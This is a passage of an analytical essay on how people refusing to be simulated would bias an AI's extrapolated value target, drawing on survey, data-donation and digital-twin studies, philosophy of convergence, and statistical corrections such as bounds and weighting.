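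A study's terms also affect how willing people are to take part. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people to rate imaginary studies in which they would talk to a language model. Each person saw 12 of 864 scenarios, which varied in seven ways, including the topic, who ran the model and how long the researchers kept the data. People were more willing to take part if the researchers anonymized the data and asked for explicit consent, and less willing if the researchers kept the data for longer or gave more people access to it.

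More surprisingly, people were no less willing when a company ran the model than when the federal government did, and they were more willing when the researchers would use the conversations to train or personalize a model. They may have thought this use made the study more useful, since perceived usefulness was one influence on their answers.

Alzughbi and colleagues excluded studies that use language models in place of participants, so their results don't show how people feel about being simulated. But the results suggest that a project could change its consent rate by changing what it promises. If people who care most about privacy respond most strongly to those promises, the promises would also change the mix of values among those who consent.

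People may also approve of a request in general but decline it themselves. *Asking for Traces* described requests to donate data, such as location records and web browsing, to 3,821 members of a German probability panel. Their general acceptance of these requests was higher than their own willingness to donate. A poll showing that most of the public approves of simulating volunteers would therefore probably overstate how many would volunteer.

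Consumers seem hostile to digital twins that companies build from records of their behaviour. In a survey by the company First Insight, reported by the trade publication Chain Store Age, 69% of people said they would trust a retailer less if it consulted digital twins rather than actual customers. Almost half had never heard of digital twins before the survey explained them. The question also contrasted twins with real feedback, which may have encouraged a negative answer.

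### Who donates personal data?

Data donation closely resembles consenting to simulation. Researchers ask people to download their records from a service such as Facebook and give them to the study. A project could use the same records to simulate the donors.

In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked more than 900 German Facebook users to donate their data. About 80% were willing, but only about a third of those managed to donate. Roughly seven in ten of the people missing from the final data had therefore agreed to donate, and an easier process might have brought many of them back. The other three in ten had declined.

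People who trusted researchers were more likely to agree to the donation and to complete it, but people who trusted Facebook were less likely to complete it. So distrust of a technology company doesn't always make people withhold their data, at least when someone else asks for it. If an AI company ran the simulation project itself, trust in the company could matter much more, and people who distrust AI developers would be more likely to be missing.

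*The blind spot in data donations*, a Dutch study with 289 participants, found that donation was related to age and to confidence with digital technology and algorithms, but not to privacy concerns or trust. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, and people who are very worried about privacy may have avoided it. But its result fits the German finding that many willing people fail at the practical steps. A project that required people to download and upload files would probably underrepresent those who are less comfortable with technology, regardless of their views on being simulated.

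The limited evidence on politics suggests that left-leaning people are more likely to agree. *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* cites earlier research in which people who were politically interested, left-leaning or heavy users of social media were more likely to donate their social media data. This fits the surplus of Democrats in the Stanford sample, the higher dropout rate among Republicans, and recent American polls that overstated Democratic support. In polls from other years, though, Republicans were more willing to take part.

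Rates of data donation vary too much to predict how many people would agree to be simulated. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) reports that 91.7% of participants in a Swiss experiment chose to donate data to an open-source AI for civic use, with rates between 90.0% and 93.3% across four versions of the request. Participants trusted the system despite seeing a moderate risk. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) reports that, among users of four social media platforms, TikTok users were the least likely to complete a donation, and the characteristics that predicted donation differed between platforms. A correction for refusal bias that worked for one kind of request might therefore fail for another.

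### Simulations fit some people better than others

People who agree to be simulated may still not get an equal say, because their simulations can misrepresent them. If simulations misrepresent some groups more often than others, the AI's target values will be skewed even if nobody refuses.

Suppose the 600 consenters in the opening case fall into two groups, 500 people whom the model imitates well and 100 whom it imitates badly. In the larger group, 150 people hold some value, and the simulations get 90% of them right. In the smaller group, 70 hold it, and the simulations get 60% of them right. For everyone else, the model gives the usual answer, that the person doesn't hold the value. The project then counts 135 holders in the larger group and 42 in the smaller one. The measured share of holders among all 600 falls from 37% to 30%, and the smaller group's 70% majority appears to be a 42%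 minority.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people from the public data set to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their twins. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance. This suggests that people with little schooling, who are already less likely to volunteer, would lose further influence because their twins are less accurate.

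The twins were not very accurate for anyone. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.20. Giving the model a person's answers to more than 500 questions raised its accuracy, measured by how close each answer came to the real one, from 73.4% to only 74.8%. The twins' answers also leaned in particular directions. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they imitated, which would be a serious flaw in a project about how much power AI should have.

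Earlier twins built from the same data had made some large errors on political and medical questions. Toubia and colleagues report that about 45% of participants supported more deportations of people in the United States illegally, compared with 26% of their twins. About 45% would refuse a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a disease with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of the twins. All of these people had agreed to take part, but their twins still missed much of the minority view on these questions.

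The 2026 revision of the Stanford study is more encouraging. Park and colleagues tested for the same distortions and measured the gap in accuracy between the groups that the simulations fit best and worst:

| Groups compared by | Simulations from demographics alone | Simulations from interviews and surveys | Participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
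| Education | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Income | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |

The last column shows how much the groups differed in repeating their own answers two weeks later. If one group's answers change more than another's, even a very good simulation will predict that group less accurately. By this standard, the richer simulations had no extra bias by ideology, education or income. The exception was religious attendance, where the gap grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. These richer simulations showed almost no overall lean towards liberal or conservative answers.

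Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Park and colleagues used a newer model and added long interviews, but they tested it on a standard survey after giving it each person's answers to the survey's other questions. Peng and colleagues used mostly new situations, and their results were still modest when they tried other models. Questions about a value target would often be unfamiliar too, so Peng and colleagues' more discouraging test may be more relevant. Better models and richer information do seem to reduce the inequality on familiar questions.

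People who are less inclined to take part may also be harder to simulate. The Stanford simulations matched 68.3% of the dropouts' answers, compared with 72.8% for those who stayed. Some of this gap may come from dropouts answering carelessly, which the researchers couldn't check because dropouts never repeated the survey. If the rest reflects a real difference, persuading reluctant people to join would only partly restore their missing views.

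A shorter interview might attract more of the people who would otherwise refuse, with little loss of accuracy. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of simulations based on interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A real 24-minute interview might do worse than random excerpts from a long one, but a project worried about refusal could reasonably accept slightly less accurate simulations of a broader group.

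The simulations also understate how much people differ, which directly affects the coherence threshold. Even the ones built from interviews and surveys had a standard deviation 87% as large as real people's, on average. Consenters would therefore seem to agree with each other more than they do, and an AI might act on a consensus that doesn't exist.

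## Does extrapolating people's values shrink the bias or enlarge it?

Extrapolation shrinks refusal bias when consenters and refusers disagree only because some of them are misinformed or haven't thought things through. If the two groups care about different things, extrapolation can leave the bias unchanged, enlarge it, or create a new one that no survey taken today would detect. Philosophers disagree about how far people's values would converge on reflection, and a leading defender of the view that they would converge has given up the original argument for it.

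### The bias formula after reflection

Arbital marks extrapolated wishes with an asterisk, as in want*. If Y* is a person's extrapolated value, the refusal bias becomes

bias = cov(p, Y*) / mean(p)

Extrapolation doesn't change the consent propensity p, because people decide whether to be simulated before anyone extrapolates their values. Someone who would consent after fifty years of reflection is still left out of the simulation if they refuse today.

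If everyone's extrapolated values are the same, Y* doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero and the bias disappears. The consent rate wouldn't matter, and a project could learn what humanity wants from a single volunteer. The bias also disappears if people still disagree but consenters and refusers have the same average Y*.

The table returns to the example in which 40% of a thousand people hold some value, including 120 of the 480 consenters and 280 of the 520 refusers:

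| What reflection does | True share | Share among consenters | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nobody's mind | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Persuades all holders to give up the value | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Persuades half of all holders to give it up | 20% | 12.5% | −7.5 points |
| Persuades half of the refusing holders only | 26% | 25% | −1 point |
| Persuades half of the consenting holders only | 34% | 12.5% | −21.5 points |

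If half the people who hold a value abandon it on reflection and nobody else adopts it, the bias halves. More generally, if reflection changes consenters' and refusers' minds at the same rates, the new bias is the old one multiplied by k − a, where k is the share of holders who keep the value and a is the share of other people who adopt it. Since k − a can't exceed 1 in size, reflection that affects both groups alike never makes the bias larger.

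The bias grows only if reflection affects the two groups differently, as in the last row. This could easily happen, because people who agree to be extrapolated may be more willing than average to revise their opinions, in which case reflection would change consenters more than refusers.

Reflection can also create a bias where there was none. Suppose 40% of consenters and 40% of refusers oppose extending human lives, so even a perfect survey of both groups would find no difference. Half of the opponents who consent object only because they expect only the rich to get the treatment, while the opponents who refuse all think a good life needs an end. Once everyone learns that the treatment would be free, opposition falls to 20% among consenters and stays at 40% among refusers. Opposition in the whole population is then 30.4%, so the bias is −10.4 points.

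Present answers may be a poor guide even over short periods. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences were unstable over time, and that AI predicted those preferences much less accurately for some groups of participants than for others. The paper does not settle which of a person's successive preferences an AI should follow, since a later answer may reflect better judgement or less attention.

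### Would reflection bring people together?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that people who had no false beliefs, knew everything relevant and reasoned correctly would all end up with the same desires. The main evidence was that moral arguments tend to produce agreement, even on some questions that once looked deadlocked. Smith thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths. If Smith is right, refusal bias would disappear with enough extrapolation.

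In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) replies that much of this agreement had other causes. Many of the winning arguments contained errors of fact or logic, or were persuasive because of who made them. Others won over people who were in no position to object, or who already shared a culture and moral vocabulary. Sobel asks for cases in which good arguments led people from radically different cultures to agree, and doubts that history offers enough of them.

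Smith's theory also needs every possible rational being to converge. Sobel points out that if agreement among actual humans were enough, we could "make ourselves right by killing dissenters". The people running a simulation project only need to know whether living refusers would come to agree with living consenters. But if dissenters refuse to take part, the remaining people will agree more, and those running the project could make a mild version of the same mistake by taking this as a sign that humanity converges.

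Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts that the original argument failed. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's arguments and make their own beliefs as consistent as they can. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants the best overall consequences, and Shcanlon adopts a rival theory based on duties. Smith would need to know which moral view was right to say which of them had reasoned badly, but convergence was meant to settle that question. If Shinger agreed to be simulated and Shcanlon refused, extrapolating Shinger's values for longer wouldn't produce Shcanlon's view.

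Smith now argues from the nature of agency that any being able to reflect on the world and act in it is subject to the same moral requirements (*Rethinking the Moral Problem*). If this is correct, and if extrapolated people would recognize it and care about it, refusal bias should shrink on basic moral questions. It could still be large on matters those requirements leave open.

Some lasting disagreements would do little harm. Sobel borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Disliking spinach is a taste, because someone who dislikes it is usually willing to eat it in a situation where they would like it. Opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because someone who holds it doesn't want to be cruel even in a situation where they would enjoy it. People with different tastes can agree that everyone should have what they like, and an AI that lets people choose their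 own food doesn't need to know how many like spinach. Ideals are harder to reconcile, and people also disagree about which of their preferences are ideals.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research group Forethought, accepts that many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people might disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a very advanced AI could help settle which consequences to expect. Extrapolation should reduce refusal bias on such questions.

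But Forethought doesn't think present agreement shows that people's deeper values are similar. People with very different philosophies all value health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology provides plenty of both, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, where they agree less. The essay compares moral reflection so far to people walking ten metres from a shared starting point. They are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they might be very far apart.

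Reflection adds to refusal bias when the reason people refuse also influences the direction their values take. If direction is unrelated to consent, consenters will scatter as widely as refusers, and reflection will add no new bias to the average, however far apart people end up. Religious conviction could affect both consent and direction. It could make someone unwilling to have their mind copied, and Forethought notes that some people would only accept a kind of reflection that cannot overturn their starting beliefs, including religious ones.

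Forethought also argues that without objective moral facts, reflection leaves too many choices open for people to converge on all of them. Two people might both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best. They could also disagree about how to reflect, such as how much to trust their first intuitions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and questions whether it is useful to look for a hidden goal that all of humanity shares.

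Another reason Yudkowsky hopes for agreement is that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would model people influencing one another and growing up "farther together", instead of extrapolating each person in isolation. This might bring people closer, but it would make refusal more damaging, because the simulated consenters would never hear the refusers' arguments and their own extrapolated values could come out differently. The bias formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that each person's Y* is the same whoever else takes part.

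Extrapolation will probably reduce the part of the bias that comes from factual mistakes. None of these arguments is a good reason to assume that the rest will disappear, including Smith's original argument, which was the most direct attempt to show that it would.

### How refusal creates false agreement

Refusal can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Suppose an AI acts only when 80% of people's extrapolated wishes agree, and that after full reflection 70 people in a hundred favour a plan and 30 oppose it, so the AI should not act. If 15 of the opponents refuse to be simulated, the project finds 70 supporters among the remaining 85 people, or 82%, and the AI acts. Thirteen such refusals would have been enough. This error would occur even if the project extrapolated the wishes of everyone it simulated perfectly.

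Whether this happens depends on how much less willing opponents are to consent. If s is the true level of support and t is the threshold, a plan that should fail will pass when opponents' consent rate, divided by supporters', is no more than

s × (1 − t) / (t × (1 − s))

For a threshold of 80%, this gives:

| True support | Opponents' consent rate as a share of supporters' |
|---|---|
| 75% | 75% or less |
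| 70% | 58% or less |
| 60% | 38% or less |
| 50% | 25% or less |

Most of the political gaps that researchers have measured are smaller than this. In the Stanford simulation study, Republicans were 91% as likely as Democrats to return for the second session. With a gap of that size, a plan would reach the threshold only if its true support was above 78%. But if opponents were 90% as likely as supporters to continue at each of five stages, a plan with 71% support would pass.

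Refusal by supporters can have the opposite effect. If 85 people in a hundred favour a plan and 30 of those supporters refuse, the project finds 55 supporters among the remaining 70 people, or 79%, and the AI doesn't act. Yudkowsky would consider this the less serious mistake, because CEV should be cautious about "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no.'" When opponents refuse, the AI has fewer objections to consider.

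Yudkowsky's rules also make the AI more cautious when it can't predict what people would want. If the project kept the 15 missing opponents in its count as people with unknown wishes, support could be anywhere from 70% to 85%, and the AI would have reason to hold back. Leaving them out would hide that uncertainty, even though the project still wouldn't know what they want.

The result might also look very precise. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on something. An AI that had modelled only consenters could report a range like that for a plan that only 70% of the whole population would support, much as the largest vaccine surveys gave precise but wrong figures.

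The AI that does the extrapolating might add false agreement of its own. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models can produce polished reconciliations of views that are still in conflict, which it calls "alignment-induced consensus". Today's simulations already understate how much people differ. If opponents are also missing, all these errors would make people seem to agree more than they do.

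Arbital argues that a minority with strong feelings should be able to influence the outcome of CEV. It says a vegan shouldn't need to take control of CEV to make it protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting animals and even a small group that strongly objected should be "decisive" in preventing it. This reasoning draws on Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each member has limited influence and can use most of it on the issue they care about most.

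A minority with strong views can influence the result only if its members consent to be simulated. Suppose 950 people in a thousand mildly favour some practice that hurts animals, and 50 oppose it 25 times as strongly. If views are weighted by strength, the opponents win by 1,250 to 950. If 60% of each group consents, they still win, by 750 to 570. But if 60% of the supporters and only 20% of the opponents consent, the supporters win by 570 to 250. This pattern is plausible for some causes. Someone who worries a great deal about animal suffering might also worry that a simulated mind could suffer, and refuse for that reason.

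### When refusing is itself a value

Some people would refuse because of the values the project is meant to measure. Suppose 300 people in a thousand believe that no AI should govern human beings, and all of them refuse to help set the goals of one. Everyone who remains accepts rule by AI, so the project finds 100% support when the true figure is 70%. The bias is 30 points whether 90% or 10% of the other 700 people consent.

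If such an objection rests on a mistake, extrapolation would remove it. Someone might refuse because they think a company will publish the model of their mind, then change their view on learning that it won't. Their absence then causes no lasting bias on that question. Gibbard's distinction helps with the remaining cases. Someone who just dislikes the thought of being modelled, as others dislike spinach, may be content if the AI leaves them alone. Someone who thinks nobody should be modelled can't be satisfied this way, because the project goes against their ideal even if it never models them.

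A consent rule also weakens the safeguard in Yudkowsky's essay that stops the attempt if people wouldn't want a machine to predict them, because the AI would check only the wishes of people who had already agreed to be modelled. They could still trigger the safeguard if they changed their minds on reflection, but the people most likely to trigger it would be left out.

The same problem arises with rights. When a questioner worried that a majority might override an inalienable right, Yudkowsky answered that the AI has to learn about the right from the person who perceives it, since "it isn't recorded anywhere else". If everyone who perceives a right not to be modelled refuses to be simulated, the AI won't find that perception in any mind it studies. It could still read their published arguments, but under CEV an argument counts only if it would persuade someone in the extrapolation base.

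Yudkowsky also considers the 5% of people who might turn out, after reflection, to be pure libertarians, opposed to anyone affecting others without their consent. He starts from humanity's collective wishes anyway, because a collective procedure can later hand decisions to individuals, while a purely individual one could never become collective. That defence assumes the libertarians are in the collective and can argue for such a change, but they seem unusually likely to refuse to be simulated.

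Refusal may also express a view about extrapolation itself. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that conditions such as full information, time to reflect and freedom from pressure are preferences about which of our preferences should count. What someone would ideally want therefore depends partly on how they want to be idealized. A person who rejects the procedure may be saying that its output wouldn't be their considered view.

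Yudkowsky partly agrees. He says CEV should consider only those desires that a person would want it to, and that between human beings, if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But he doesn't extend this rule to a powerful AI, because carrying out a mistaken wish could kill the person who made it. Forethought suspects that many people today would find their idealized self undesirably alien. Adding extrapolated versions of these people to the base would correct the count, but they wouldn't recognize the views being added as their own.

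A project could instead record the refusal as an opinion, and count a person who says that no AI should rule as one vote against AI rule. This requires no simulation, but the project would have to ask people why they refused, because those who don't reply may have no objection at all, as the South Australian trial showed. It would also count refusers' present opinions alongside the opinions everyone else reached after reflection. On the narrow question of whether an AI should govern people at all, that difference seems acceptable because it lets the project include those who object.

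### Would the consenters protect the refusers?

An optimist might reply that if leaving refusers out is unfair, consenters who knew more and thought longer would realize this and tell the AI to give refusers their proper weight.

Arbital uses this reasoning to justify leaving out animals, intelligent aliens and the dead. If we ought to include them, our extrapolated wishes will do so, and if we ought not to, building them in from the start would make a mistake permanent. It also gives other reasons, and most of them don't fit people who are alive and have declined:

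| Reason for leaving a group out | Whom Arbital has in mind | Does it apply to living refusers? |
|---|---|---|
| Their welfare may not matter morally | Mammals | No |
| Their extrapolated wishes may be alien or horrifying | Mammals and aliens | No more than to consenters |
| They can't protest or withdraw political support | Mammals, aliens and the dead | No |
| People in the base can add them later | All three | Yes |

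Arbital remarks that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" for leaving him out. Living people who refuse to be simulated could object to being left out as soon as it happens. They can also vote, go to court and campaign against the project, though some of them would protest just as loudly if the project modelled them without permission.

The only reason that does apply would also let the developers extrapolate nobody but themselves, as Arbital points out, since their own wishes would bring in everyone else if including them were right. Arbital rejects this conclusion on grounds of fairness and the need for political support. Its reasons for including powerless people, such as young children, fit refusers well too. Refusers will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if it ignored them, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary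 that people can agree on in advance.

A commenter on the article doubts that any boundary is so natural. People could also argue for weighting everyone by their present influence, or for counting future generations. The commenter suggests giving each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight the project. A base of only consenting people also does badly by this standard, because it gives no influence to some of the people with the strongest reasons to fight.

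In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret tests the optimistic reply by imagining a CEV based only on the head of an AI company, and another based only on men. Few people would accept either plan. The executive or the men might, after enough reflection, care about everyone else as much as themselves, but the risk that they wouldn't is too great. Moret uses the comparison to argue for including animals, but it applies even more directly to a CEV based only on people who consent, who are also an unrepresentative group of humans.

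Moret also argues, against Arbital, that if including animals could lead to terrible results, then membership of the base must affect what the AI does, so Arbital can't also assume that leaving a group out makes no difference. Refusers would still be much safer than animals. Moret expects almost any group of people, after reflection, to care more about other humans than humanity as a whole would care about animals. Consenters and refusers also belong to the same families, which was not true of the executive and most of the world.

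Even if the 85 simulated people in the 70/30 example agree that the 15 missing people should count equally, they still need to know what those 15 would want. If they assume that refusers resemble consenters, support stays at 82% and the AI acts, but if they assume that all the refusers are opposed, support falls to 70% and the AI does not act.

Consenters could care about refusers' welfare without respecting their wishes. Those who are sure that longer lives are good might sincerely want to give them to refusers who don't want them. Consenters who did respect refusers' wishes would have to use some of their own influence to defend them. Arbital describes this arrangement as fair for people who want to protect animals, but it's harder to justify when those needing protection are other people with wishes of their own.

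Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to take away the influence of the other 20%, and he sees no way for the programmers to rule this out in advance without imposing their own values. One proposed precaution is a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. A refuser could do this job without being simulated, although a single yes-or-no verdict would only crudely represent everyone left out of the simulation.

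Arbital suggests a more elaborate check, in which the AI would use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result for everyone. If the result was rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else. This might stop cruel consenters from harming refusers. But the contributors chose to build the AI, so they are probably even less like the refusers than ordinary consenters are, and they might not notice if the outcome was bad only by the refusers' standards.

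*Position* instead sets fixed requirements, such as honesty and obedience to law, that even extrapolated wishes can't override. These would protect refusers however few people took part. Even if a skewed group of simulated people concluded that deceiving people was good for them, the AI couldn't do it. But the requirements don't settle whether to extend human lives or how much power an AI should have, so refusal could still distort the answers to those questions. Fixed rules can also be mistaken, which is partly why Yudkowsky left a bill of rights out of CEV's starting procedure. He guessed that if he tried to list ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

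### Majorities, minorities and people who want to do harm

Thomas Cederborg argues that minorities would be in danger even if everyone took part. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he considers an AI that always chooses an option if a majority prefers it to every alternative. If 51% of people agree on everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, the AI will do so. In ordinary politics, a majority with such a mild preference would give up the idea because persecution risks civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk.

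Selective refusal could turn a hostile minority into a majority of those simulated. If 40% of people want to harm the rest and all of them consent, but only 60% of the others consent, the project will simulate 40 hostile people for every 36 others.

Bostrom's parliamentary model doesn't solve this. Its members bargain as though a random draw would decide the outcome, which gives even a small group something to bargain with, but *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* shows that this gives the most power to people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky accepts the objection and gives an example in a note added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. A 1% chance of hell then cancels out a 99% chance of the best future, so everyone else would give up almost anything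 to avoid the draw.

Refusal would change these odds too. If everyone who wants a hell consents and only half of everyone else does, their share roughly doubles to 2%, and a hell half as bad would give them the same power. If hateful people refused instead, everyone else would be safer. Refusal bias therefore isn't always harmful, but a project couldn't count on hateful people refusing.

Cederborg argues that all such plans have these problems because they build an AI to do what a group wants, and nothing ensures that a group's wishes are safe for each of its members. The essay's example is Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else would prefer Dave to be someone who doesn't, and the AI can change him without side effects, so an AI that does what the group wants will change him. Cederborg argues that a safe design must give each person meaningful influence over the AI's goals for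 them.

The example is less worrying as a prediction than it looks, because it assumes that nobody cares about personal autonomy, and most people do. But it shows that Dave's safety depends on what other people happen to value. Taking part in the simulation would hardly help him, since he is one person among billions.

The influence that Cederborg recommends could help refusers more than consenters' goodwill would, if people could use it without being simulated. Dave could tell the AI to leave his habits alone, and a refuser could turn down a longer life for themselves. But a refuser who thinks that no AI should govern anyone also wants something for other people, and control over how the AI treats the refuser wouldn't provide that.

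## Can the refusers' missing values be recovered?

The refusers' missing values can be recovered only in part. A project can always calculate the range in which the true figure must lie, but that range is usually too wide to be much use. To narrow it, the project has to assume something about refusers that the consenters' data can't confirm. Weighting removes much of the bias when refusers differ from consenters in known ways, such as age or education. Other methods are designed for cases where the value itself makes people refuse, but in a Norwegian test two standard ones gave estimates further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

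The methods are easy to compare using the example from the bias formulas. Of 1,000 people, 400 hold a particular value, but only 120 of the 480 who consent do, so the uncorrected result is 25% instead of 40%.

### Bounds that assume nothing about refusers

The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 1989 that missing answers can only do so much damage. If none of the 520 refusers hold the value, the true share is 120 in 1,000, or 12%. If all of them hold it, the true share is 640 in 1,000, or 64%. With a consent rate of c and a share of s among consenters, the truth lies between

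c × s and c × s + (1 − c)

The range is as wide as the refusal rate, and it holds whatever made people refuse.

Bounds this wide can still be useful. The upper bound of 64% is below a two-thirds coherence threshold, so the project would know that the AI shouldn't act on this value, even without knowing whether 15% or 60% of people hold it. Showing that a value reaches the threshold is much harder, because c × s has to be at least that high. If fewer than two-thirds of people consent, even unanimous agreement among consenters wouldn't show that a value meets the two-thirds threshold. With 95% consenting and a threshold of 80%, at least 84% of consenters would have to agree. For a survey like Pew's, with a cumulative response rate of 3%, the bounds on any answer are 97 points wide.

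An AI that acted only when the bounds allowed it would rarely mistake false agreement for real agreement, but it would also rarely act. The project could narrow the range to 25%–64% by assuming that refusers are at least as likely as consenters to hold the value. That assumption is correct in the example. The opposite assumption would give a range of 12%–25%, which excludes the true figure.

### Weighting

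Weighting counts each consenter in inverse proportion to their consent propensity. If pᵢ is the propensity of consenter i, and Yᵢ is 1 if they hold the value and 0 if they don't, the estimate is

sum of (Yᵢ / pᵢ) ÷ sum of (1 / pᵢ)

with both sums taken over consenters only. In the village example, 24% of villagers and 72% of city dwellers consent, so each consenting villager counts as 4.17 people and each consenting city dweller as 1.39. The 84 villagers and 36 city dwellers who hold the value then stand for 350 and 50 people. Together they make 400 in 1,000, which is the correct 40%.

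*Survey Statistics* (2025) explains that weighting assumes refusal is ignorable, and that assumption holds in this example. In the other village example, where the value itself makes people refuse, weighting leaves the estimate at 25%.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the value itself makes people refuse, but the project also knows something related to it about everyone it asked, such as whether they belong to a religion. How well weighting works depends on how often that characteristic matches the value:

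| Share of people for whom the characteristic matches the value | Estimate after weighting |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 25% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 100% | 40% |

Even adjusting for a characteristic that matches the value in 80% of people removes less than a third of the bias. Few facts in official records predict moral views that well.

The best-known large attempt at weighting concerns UK Biobank, the health study that only 5.5% of those invited joined. van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared its members with census records of people who were the right age and lived in the right areas. The census makes a good standard because about 95% of people responded to it. The researchers estimated each member's probability of joining from ten characteristics, including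 age, education, region and self-reported health, and from combinations of them. The weighted averages came much closer to the census:

| | Census | UK Biobank | UK Biobank, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Report poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Have a university education | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |

The weights used all three of these characteristics, so we would expect a close match. The main result is about relationships between characteristics, such as the link between having a job and reporting poor health. On average, weighting removed 87% of the bias in these relationships when both characteristics were yes-or-no, and 78% when both were measured on a scale, such as age and years of education.

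In a harder test that is more relevant to simulation, van Alten and colleagues left both characteristics in a yes-or-no pair out of the weights, and the remaining characteristics still removed about 69% of the bias. But the omitted characteristics were also demographic and closely related to those that remained, as home ownership is to car ownership. None of the 21 relationships they tested involved an attitude or a moral belief. The researchers also warn that personality, which the census doesn't measure, may affect who joins.

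### The cost of large weights

Weighting makes the sample less informative, because a few people stand in for many. In the village example, the 480 weighted consenters give about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. The loss is far larger in UK Biobank, whose half a million members give, on average, as much information as a representative sample about 32% as large. Schoeler and colleagues calculated a separate set of weights for the same study, giving some members a weight of 0.02 and others 50.

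The standard warning about this is a daily poll that the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran during the 2016 American presidential election. It had Donald Trump ahead when almost every other poll favoured Hillary Clinton. One of its roughly 3,000 panel members was a 19-year-old black man from Illinois who supported Trump. *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew* (Miller, 2016) quotes the New York Times's finding that he sometimes counted for 30 times as much as the average member and 300 times as much as the least weighted one. At that weight he made up about 1% of the sample, enough to improve Trump's margin by a point. The Week's *How a single 19-year-old man in Illinois wildly skewed a major poll* reports that the poll weighted very small groups and also weighted people by how they had voted before.

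The Los Angeles Times, in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016), disputed that weighting was the main reason for its poll's unusual results. The objection was reasonable, since one percentage point can't explain why the poll differed from almost all the others. The poll's final reading put Trump ahead by a little more than 3 points, and Shook (2016) celebrated it as one of the great contrarian forecasts. But Trump won the presidency while losing the national vote by about 2 points. The poll therefore missed the national margin by about 5 points, whereas the polling averages, which had Clinton ahead by 3.2, missed by about 1.

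In a project with 480 consenters, someone with 30 times the average weight would supply 6% of the value target, and any flaw in that person's simulation would also have 30 times the usual weight. The people with the largest weights may also be the ones simulated least accurately. People with little education volunteer less, so weighting counts them more heavily, and Peng and colleagues found that digital twins imitated them less accurately. Capping the largest weights would limit these errors but restore some of the refusal bias. Weighting also affects people's reasons for refusing, because it passes a refuser's influence to consenters who resemble them.

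### When the value itself makes people refuse

Weighting could in principle correct for non-ignorable refusal if the project knew how much holding a value lowers the chance of consent. But as Matei and Ranalli point out, the project can't estimate this from consenters alone, so it needs extra information.

They suggest looking at what respondents leave out. They treat refusing a whole survey as an extreme form of skipping questions, and use each respondent's skipped questions to estimate a general "will to respond". A simulation project could similarly give more weight to the consenters who share least, such as those who withhold their messages or rule out certain topics. This assumes that the same attitude leads people to hold some things back and to refuse altogether. That seems doubtful for people who refuse on principle, since someone who thinks nobody should be modelled may have little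 in common with someone who hides an embarrassing illness.

Another approach is to try out different assumptions and see how much the result changes. Si and colleagues start with the best available prediction of each person's answer from characteristics known for everyone. They measure how far the average prediction for everyone differs from the average for respondents, in standard deviations, and multiply this gap by

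[φ + (1 − φ) × ρ] / [φ × ρ + (1 − φ)]

Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers among respondents. The researcher chooses the number φ, which describes why people refuse. At φ = 0, refusal depends only on the known characteristics and the multiplier is ρ. At φ = 1, refusal depends only on the answer itself and the multiplier is 1/ρ.

Suppose the gap is 0.1 standard deviations. If predictions are good (ρ = 0.8), the correction lies between 0.08 and 0.125 standard deviations, so the choice of φ hardly matters. If predictions are poor (ρ = 0.2), it lies between 0.02 and 0.5. For a value held by 40% of people, that range is roughly 1 to 24 percentage points. A project could use this to identify which of its results depend heavily on φ, but it can't determine the true φ from the data.

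### Going back to refusers

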